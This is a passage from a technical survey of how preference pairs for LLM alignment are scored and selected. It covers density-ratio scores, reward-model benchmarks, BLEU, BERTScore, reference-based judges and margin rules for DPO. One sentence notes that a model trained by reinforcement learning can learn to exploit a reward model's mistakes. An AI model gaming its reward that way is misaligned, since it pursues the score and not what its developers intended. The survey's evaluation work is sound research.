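The two models in the ratio need not be the before and after of one DPO run. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW* (short for "density ratio of strong over weak"), score a response with any two models from the same family, one of which follows human preferences better:

$$s(x,y) = \log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the strong model, $\pi_W$ is the weak one, and the difference between the logarithms is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The strong model should assign a good response a much higher probability than the weak model does. A response can be probable simply because it is short or uses common words, but this affects both models, so taking the ratio helps correct for it.

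Xu and colleagues tried 221 pairs of models, 121 from the Mistral-7B family and 100 from Llama-8B. For each pair, they measured the gap between the two models on Arena-Hard and the accuracy of the resulting score on RewardBench. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, when the gap was near zero, and rose strongly as the gap grew. Pairing the models from before and after a round of DPO was often not the best choice. In models trained with several rounds of DPO, replacing the previous round's model with the untuned base model gave better scores.

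The rule has exceptions. Meta's official Llama instruct model did well on Arena-Hard but worked less well as the strong model than its score predicted. Xu and colleagues suspect that it owed its score to heavy training on example answers more than to preference training. Their RewardBench results contain another exception. A DPO-trained Mistral model was the strong model in several pairs, and the score was 71.9 with the base model as the weak one but 77.2 with a fine-tuned model that should have been closer to it:

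| Scorer | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 84.2 |
| Dr. SoW, DPO model over fine-tuned model, with added instructions | 82.6 |
| Best trained Mistral-7B reward model | 80.4 |
| DPO model over fine-tuned model | 77.2 |
| DPO model over base model | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned model over base model | 67.0 |
| DPO model as judge | 50.0 |

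(ArmoRM's figure is higher here than in its own paper because Xu and colleagues averaged only the four main categories.)

The added instructions raised the score from 77.2 to 82.6. Another model first classifies each prompt as chat, safety, or maths and code. For safety prompts and for maths and code prompts, both models in the ratio receive guidelines and examples for that subject before computing their probabilities. Accuracy rose most on reasoning, from 73.8% to 88.0%, but fell on difficult chat prompts, from 60.5% to 56.8%. When the same DPO model was given the same instructions but prompted as an ordinary judge, without the ratio, it did no better than chance (bottom row).

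Xu and colleagues present Dr. SoW as a way to avoid human annotation, but the strong model in their best pair had already been trained with DPO, so most of the labelling had been done earlier, in another project. The pair in which neither model had any preference training scored only 67.0.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on pairs labelled by different scorers. On AlpacaEval with a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 40.7% with Dr. SoW's labels and to 55.2% with ArmoRM's. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 22.3% to 37.4% with Dr. SoW and 30.6% with ArmoRM. Of these two tests, only Arena-Hard supports the paper's claim to beat the best reward models. Length may explain part of the lead there, since the Dr. SoW model's answers were 35% longer than the ArmoRM model's. A version that used the safety instructions for every prompt wrote the longest answers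 and had the highest Arena-Hard win rate, 39.4%.

### Accuracy and known failures

RewardBench no longer separates the best reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top models score above 95%, and that some of the harder chat labels come from GPT-4, so the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%, except in a category for questions with several right answers.

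The top model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge. The Skywork model's accuracy was 96.7% on safety and 77.6% on maths, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Many other leading reward models scored below 50% on these instructions. A reward model's margin is least reliable on prompts like the goldfish poem, with its rule about the letter g.

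Style and length cause larger errors. RM-Bench has an easy version, and a hard version in which superficial cues such as formatting and length can point to the wrong response. Peng and colleagues ran eight established open reward models on both, and on a set of human preferences. These are the results for four of them and for WildReward, where guessing gives 50%:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Human preferences |
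|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 42.1% | 63.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4% | 80.4% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 69.7% | 62.5% |

Three of the eight established models fell below 50% on the hard version, and even ArmoRM, which corrects for verbosity, lost about 25 points. The test changes style and length together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. WildReward held up best, perhaps because users complain about long answers that are wrong. No model matched more than 65% of the human preferences. As with LLM judges, a wide margin may therefore reflect little more than length and formatting.

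The nearest evidence on how reward models handle unfamiliar topics comes from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model against 17 reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning, and dropped more when it was built on a different base model from the one being trained. High benchmark scores did not prevent either problem. Reinforcement learning is a harsher test than selection, though, because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Picking the best of 16 finished responses is closer to selection, and benchmark scores predicted how well 113 reward models did at it (correlation 0.87).

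A small amount of training data can also shift a reward model on one topic without much effect elsewhere. In Peng and colleagues' data, users had sometimes complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request, and the team corrected 572 of the resulting labels, about 0.3% of the total. This raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that should be refused, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts that should be answered. A developer selecting safety data would need to test the two kinds of prompt separately, since an average over the whole benchmark would hide most of the change.

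## How does a reference answer score a pair?

A reference-based score compares each response in a pair with a reference answer to the same prompt. A developer can count the words that the response and reference share, convert both texts to vectors and measure how close they are, or give an LLM judge the reference and have it make the comparison.

### Word overlap

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) began as a way to grade machine translations. It measures how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in the reference:

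$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are usually a quarter each. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference uses it, so "Paris Paris Paris" can't get a perfect score. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score when the response's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$, because a response of one or two words likely to be in the reference would otherwise score very well.

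Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris is the capital of France". These are the scores when BLEU counts only single words:

| Response | Matching words | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon is the capital of France" (wrong) | 5/6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| "It is Paris" (right) | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The margin is wide and favours the wrong response. Counting longer sequences makes it wider still. With all four lengths, the Lyon response scores 0.76 and the right one scores zero, because neither of its two-word sequences is in the reference. (Software often replaces such zeros with small numbers.)

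BLEU can also use several references, which would help here. It credits a match with any of them and bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the response. If we add "It is Paris" as a reference, the correct response's single-word score rises to 1, while the Lyon response's stays at 0.83.

A related measure, ROUGE, instead counts how much of the reference appears in the response. It also scores the Lyon response higher when the original reference is the only one.

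### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, so a paraphrase can score well without sharing any words with the reference. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the reference's embedding $u$ and the response's embedding $v$ is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Lee and colleagues use this kind of similarity in their reference-based experiments. However, a single embedding can lose details of a long response.

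BERTScore uses one embedding per token instead. It pairs each token in the response with the most similar token in the reference and averages these similarities to get a precision $P$. Pairing each reference token with the most similar response token and averaging gives a recall $R$, and the final score is usually $2PR/(P+R)$. The embedding of a token depends on the words around it, so "bank" has different embeddings in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

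Neither method is sure to solve the Lyon problem. Lyon and Paris are both French cities, and the other five words are identical, so every token in the wrong response has a close match. The correct response, "It is Paris", has no close match for "capital" or "France", which lowers its recall.

### A judge that sees the reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) presents two judge prompts for comparing a pair of responses. With RefEval, the judge picks the response that follows the instruction better, checking facts against the reference and marking down material that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge considers only which response is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

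A capable judge should recognize that "It is Paris" agrees with the reference and that the Lyon answer contradicts it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on 2,000 responses, half of them correct, to reasoning questions with known answers. A program that parses and matches mathematical answers classified 67.0% of the responses correctly, but its accuracy was close to chance when the answer was text. GPT-4o classified 93.2% correctly.

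Judges still make mistakes when they can see the reference answer. On a harder set of 1,000 responses, chosen because five strong judges had split three to two over them, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6%. About 71% of these responses were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have done almost as well. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached 87.9%. Yan and colleagues left out open-ended questions, where agreement with a reference is harder to define.

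### Where references come from and what they cost

Some training datasets already include a good answer to each prompt. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 training mixture. People had written 45% of the answers to these prompts, and models had written the rest.

Developers can also have a strong model write the references. For the same 50,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues paid $237 for answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $92 for o4-mini and $23 for DeepSeek-V3. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3. The most expensive of these cost about half a cent per prompt.

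Chang and colleagues point out that having someone write a good answer to a complex, open-ended prompt can cost more than a preference judgment. Paying for a new reference just to decide whether to buy a label would therefore defeat the purpose.

Once the references exist, BLEU takes very little compute. The faster of two implementations that Chang and colleagues timed took 0.8 milliseconds per example, compared with 39 milliseconds for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A judge with a reference needs at least as much compute as one without, since it has more text to process.

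A developer with good references can also simply train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Any method that uses references to score pairs should therefore beat both supervised fine-tuning and the untrained model.

### BLEU's agreement with human preferences

Chang and colleagues measured how often BLEU picks the response that people prefer, using about 890 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' responses. They left out ties.

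| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.)

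This is surprisingly good for a measure that ignores meaning. In one pair, for example, the prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One response labelled the two languages and gave the right figure, 6.1 billion, as the reference did. It scored 0.18, while the other response scored 0.10.

Agreement rose as the number of references grew to five, but the gain may not come from number alone, because each step added a different model. The two-reference version used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Claude, one of the best single sources, was not added until the fourth step.

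The length of a reference matters as much as the strength of the model that writes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, and Claude's 1.6 times. Across reference models, agreement tended to fall as the gap in length grew (correlation −0.78). A developer using BLEU should probably ask for references about as long as the responses in the pool.

Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, both rescaled to match, agreed with users' preferences more often than either did alone. The two evidently make different mistakes. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did badly on maths and reasoning, where a correct solution can take many forms.

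### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method they call BLEUBERI. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more probable. They trained on 5,000 of the 50,000 prompts, picking the ones on which the starting model's own response had the lowest BLEU score. These are average results on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator:

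| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with an 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

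Training with BLEU as the reward came fairly close to training with a reward model. Two of the paper's co-authors, who did not know which model had written what, judged the BLEU-trained 7B model at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% and 52.5% of 120 comparisons. But BLEU did not beat training longer to imitate the same references, and on the 3B model it was clearly worse. Chang and colleagues say that no comparison between these two kinds of training is strictly fair. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to prefer BLEU as a reward when a developer could train the model to imitate the references.

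Their test of which prompts to train on is closer to data selection. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random prompts, and 33.4 after training on the 1,000 with the highest scores, which is slightly below its average before training. The result may not carry over to DPO, because BLEU was both the selection score and the reward, and the training used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The method also requires a reference answer for every prompt in the pool, including the ones it discards.

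The choice of reference model also had a large effect. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, training with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro left the average at 34.6, almost where it started, although Gemini was then at the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Training with Claude's references raised it to 42.4. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model in training could write at most 512, so it couldn't match their length.

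### RefEval and RefMatch

Shi and colleagues tested their judge prompts on 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The pairs came from five datasets with human labels: the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries written to particular instructions) and HREF (general instruction-following). GPT-4o wrote the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. This is the average accuracy of the 11 judges:

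| Judge prompt | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's base prompt, no reference | 83.1% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 83.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | 84.6% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
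| RefEval | 86.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

RefEval scores 6.8 points higher than the base prompt. Better general instructions account for 1.4 of those points, since the team's own prompt without a reference scores 73.7%. The reference and the advice on using it add the other 5.4. The advice seems to matter a lot, because adding a reference to LLMBar's prompt raised its score by only 1.7 points.

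Weak judges improved most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the base prompt to 72.3% with the better prompt and 77.5% with RefEval. Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better without the reference (83.3% against 82.4%). When GPT-4o judged against its own references, RefEval reached 87.6%, compared with 86.9% for the base prompt.

A reference mainly gives a weaker judge knowledge from a stronger model, so a judge as good as the model that wrote the reference gains little from it. People can add knowledge that a strong judge lacks by correcting the references. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself and 88.4% after people corrected some of them.

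References also helped when judges graded each response separately from 1 to 5, raising the 11 judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. Running RefEval with references from several models and taking a majority vote added less than a point on the four datasets where this was tested, so extra references seem to help a judge less than they help BLEU.

### Training on pairs chosen with a reference

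The training experiments in the same paper compare several scorers on one task. Shi and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to the 60,000 instructions in UltraFeedback. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction. A scorer picked the best and worst of the five as the chosen and rejected responses, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. For RefEval and the judge without references, the model scored its own responses by comparing all ten possible pairs per instruction, 600,000 pairs in total.

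| Scorer | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Every scorer improved on imitation, which BLEUBERI did not achieve. RefEval did about as well as ArmoRM on Llama and somewhat better on Qwen. Most Arena-Hard figures have error ranges of 2 to 3 points either way, so only RefEval's 3.2-point lead over ArmoRM on AlpacaEval with Qwen looks reliable. BERTScore and ROUGE scored much lower on AlpacaEval. A small judge given no reference produced better pairs than a mechanical comparison with a good reference.

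Shi and colleagues describe their method as self-improvement that needs no outside feedback, but the references that set the standard all came from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. When GPT-4o mini wrote the references instead, Llama's AlpacaEval result with RefEval fell from 73.1 to 44.4, mostly because imitation alone had reached only 28.7. With GPT-4o mini's references, RefEval led the judge without references by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

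These experiments test how well each scorer picks two responses out of five. All the scorers started from the same prompts, so the results don't show whether reference-based scores are useful for choosing which prompts to keep.

### BERTScore as the only signal

BERTScore did worse in a September 2026 experiment on a different task. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct a short text from the activations it had produced in a language model. The reference was the source text itself, so it could not be wrong. For each text, a Qwen3-4B model wrote eight reconstructions, and the researchers used a score to choose the best and worst for a round of DPO.

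The measure of quality was how well another model could answer questions from the reconstruction alone. "Gist" questions were about the main point and "detail" questions were about a specific fact. A judge compared the answers with the source text.

| Score used to choose pairs | Gist | Detail | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.424 |
| BERTScore | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.423 |
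| Gist | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.348 |
| Detail | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.364 |

Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore slightly lowered both quality measures. Training on pairs chosen by the question-based scores raised both measures a lot but lowered BERTScore. The losses are small enough to be noise, especially as runs used one random seed by default. The question-based scores had an advantage because the same judge chose the training pairs and graded the results.

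Oddly, BERTScore itself did not rise. Part of the problem may be that DPO learned little from these pairs, rather than learning the wrong thing. BERTScore did help in Shi and colleagues' chat experiments, and it matched BLEU as a reward in Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning when both metrics used five references. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to test BERTScore before relying on it, but it does not rule out using BERTScore for chat data.

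### When one reference is a poor standard

Open-ended requests are hard to score against a reference answer. Two good poems about goldfish may share almost no phrases, so a poem's similarity to a reference poem is weak evidence of its quality. The mean score of a prompt's responses has the same weakness. A low mean could indicate bad responses or a prompt with many good answers, so a rule that keeps prompts with high means would probably favour factual questions with one standard wording.

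Training with BLEU still worked almost as well as training with the reward model on the creative tasks in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. BLEU's errors on single prompts may partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. They cancel out less when a developer keeps only the pairs with the widest score margins, because an accidental match in wording can produce a wide margin.

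Some prompts have several good answers that differ in substance. A request for a way to sort a list in Python has at least two, and a reference that uses one will count against a response that uses another. RefEval's instruction to discourage material beyond the reference can also penalise a useful warning that the reference omits. Using several references helps if they differ, but references from five models add little if they all recommend the same method.

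An error in the reference is worse, because it can reverse the preference without narrowing the margin. If the reference said that Lyon was the capital of France, all three methods could favour the wrong response. RefEval's prompt describes the reference as "effective and factually correct", which makes a weak judge less likely to flag an error in it. The risk is greater when the same model wrote the reference and some of the responses, because those responses may repeat the reference's mistakes and will tend to share its style. A developer could get references from two unrelated models and have a person review the prompts where the references contradict each other.

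## Which pairs are worth keeping: close ones, clear ones or good ones?

Selecting pairs by score requires a rule, and the published rules contradict each other. Some keep close pairs, in which the two responses have similar scores. Others keep clear pairs, in which the scores differ widely, or prioritize the quality of the chosen response. Several of these rules beat random selection in their own papers, so the details of the experiments matter.

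### Noise and information

Suppose that both responses in a pair have true scores, and that people choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The chance that a label contradicts the scores is then $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap:

| True gap | Label contradicts the scores | Uncertainty about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.99 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.53 bits |
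| 4 | 2% | 0.13 bits |

The last column is the label's entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Higher entropy is a reason to keep close pairs, because a model learns little from a label that anyone could have predicted. But the middle column shows a drawback, which is that nearly half of the labels on the closest pairs favour the response with the lower score, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show which ones.

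Whether a close pair is worth labelling depends partly on why its scores are close. A scorer may give the two goldfish poems the same score because it never learned to check first letters, in which case a label would add new information. But the poems may also be equally good, and then the label is close to a coin toss. The margin alone can't distinguish these cases. More labels per pair would, but Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that measuring an even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels for a single pair.

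### Keeping close pairs

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied training in rounds, where the developer buys labels for new pairs in each round. They ranked the unlabelled pairs by implicit reward margin. Labelling the pairs with small margins generally worked better than labelling those with large margins or a random set, both in a single round and over several. They also suggested spending more of the labelling budget in the early rounds.

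Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a similar rule to pairs that already had labels. Their selector was a Llama-3 model with preference training, compared with its own earlier checkpoint. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps and used them to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, with DPO. These are its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, which started at 2.6:

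| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The rule beat a random tenth of the pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the sampling error on a win rate near 18% is a little over one point. None of the four leads is convincing alone, though all four favor the rule. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models, the rule had a larger lead over random selection on RewardBench, 1.3 to 4.0 points.

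However, the rule first keeps the pairs that the selector ranks most strongly against the label, rather than the closest pairs, because it sorts by the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's without taking the absolute value. If the selector ranks more than 10% of pairs against their labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of such pairs. That much disagreement would be ordinary, since in Xu and colleagues' tests the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Mistral model ranked 28% of RewardBench pairs wrongly. Qi and colleagues exclude negative gaps as undesirable in their theoretical argument, but the procedure selects them first.

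### Keeping clear pairs

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite rule, starting from the effect of noise. If a pair has a true margin of 2, the better response should win 88% of the time. If random errors raise or lower that margin by 2 with equal probability, the better response wins 98% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, or 74% on average. A model fitted to these labels would infer a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true one.

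Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. Selecting pairs with wide margins has the opposite effect, because errors rarely flip their labels and because some of those margins are wide only because an error happened to widen them. The two effects can offset each other, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

To test the idea, the team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time. The external margin came from a Skywork reward model. The implicit margin came from a small model that had gone through DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Both were signed, so a negative margin means that the scorer disagreed with the label. GPT-4 judged the win rates:

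| Pairs kept | TL;DR (summaries) | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Widest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Widest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
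| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with negative margins did much worse. But choosing pairs with a wide margin from one scorer could also do worse than random selection. On TL;DR, the pairs with the widest implicit margins gave a win rate 16 points lower.

The combined rule was the only one that did well on all three datasets. It converts each margin into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then merges them:

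$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two scorers at 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give 0.69, so a pair needs support from both to rank near the top. The formula assumes that the scorers make independent mistakes, and a simple linear rule with hand-tuned limits converts their scores into probabilities. The result is therefore better used for ranking than as a true probability.

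The combined rule also helped with on-policy responses. Over three rounds of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 44.5% with 20,000 pairs per round and 48.5% with the best 5,000.

Lin and colleagues give a different argument for keeping clear pairs. With one label per pair, a preference that 60% of people share gets the same training target as one that 99% share. If $p$ is the probability that the chosen response wins and $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two responses, the training loss differs from the average over many labellers by $(1-p)\Delta$. They conclude that wide gaps reduce this error, since $p$ approaches 1. But $\Delta$ grows as $1-p$ shrinks. For gaps of 0.2, 2 and 4 the error is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.07, so it is largest for the middle gap, and close pairs do nearly as well as very clear ones. The derivation averages $1-p$ and $\Delta$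 separately, although under the Bradley-Terry model $\Delta$ determines $p$.

In one experiment, GPT-4 labelled 512 pairs from Anthropic-HH twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the widest reward margins, more than half got the same verdict every time, and GPT-4 matched the original human labels 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the narrowest margins, fewer than 40% got the same verdict every time, and GPT-4 matched the human labels less than half the time.

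The team then trained reward models on the pairs with the widest margins and used them for reinforcement learning. In a separate test, they filtered the pairs for DPO. The table gives GPT-4's win rates for the trained models against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Model and training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset | Share of pairs in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
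| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

Both subset columns show the best result from several subset sizes, which favours them in the comparison with the full dataset. Results tended to fall when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the pairs, and they suspect that the reward models then learned too simple a preference. Filtering made the reward models more confident than random selection did, with wider margins in favour of the chosen response, but no more accurate on test pairs.

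### Avoiding the worst rejected response

The experiments described so far selected from existing pairs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, built their own from on-policy responses. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a model generated 200 responses and ArmoRM scored them. The researchers kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and the four nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. These make 21 possible pairs. They trained four models on each kind of pair, for a total of 84.

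In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response that scored two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one that scored two below. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual pairing of the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

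A gap of four standard deviations is still wide, so this result mostly supports choosing clear pairs, though not the most extreme ones. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. With 200 responses to choose from, the worst may be bad in some obvious way that teaches the model little about ordinary answers.

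Their practical recipe takes the chosen response from the whole set and uses the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response that scores two standard deviations below the mean. But if scores follow a bell curve, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the recipe's rejected responses tend to score higher than the ones that tested best.

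With 400 responses per prompt, the recipe reached 49.1, compared with 42.0 for highest-lowest pairs. The paper that introduced SimPO reported 48.2 for ordinary DPO with only five responses per prompt, so most of the recipe's gain came from avoiding the harm that extra sampling does to the usual method.

### The quality of the chosen response

A margin doesn't show how good either response is. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In one experiment, the researchers kept the best response to each prompt as the chosen one and paired it with steadily worse rejected responses. In the other, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response. They used reward-model scores to define quality and took prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2.

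The margin widens in both experiments, so if only the margin mattered, both should help about equally. Comparing them therefore gives some evidence about the effect of quality. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the result, which is that DPO should come close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones are on-policy.

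The rejected response still matters. Xiao and colleagues' Llama model scored 13.6 points lower when the chosen responses stayed the same but the rejected ones became nearly as good. One explanation that fits both findings is that the rejected response has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, but making it even worse adds little.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the difference between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if both responses are poor. The researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on pairs in which even the chosen response came from a weak model. With chosen responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the trained model scored on average 0.4 points higher than the official Tulu 3 model, which was trained on much better chosen responses. With chosen responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths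 problems, rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

Imitation alone can hardly explain that gain, so DPO is not always close to supervised fine-tuning. The result shows that a developer can improve a model without excellent chosen responses. Better responses might still help at the same margin, and the result doesn't rule this out because the two sets of preference data may differ in margin as well as quality. A selection rule can also use both kinds of information, as Lee and colleagues' Alignment Data Map does with quality and variability.

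### Agreement between separate ratings

A single margin can hide the fact that one response is better on one aspect and worse on another. If one goldfish poem follows the instructions better and the other is more helpful, the two differences can cancel out. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) reports explicit conflicts of this kind in nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four aspects of each response.

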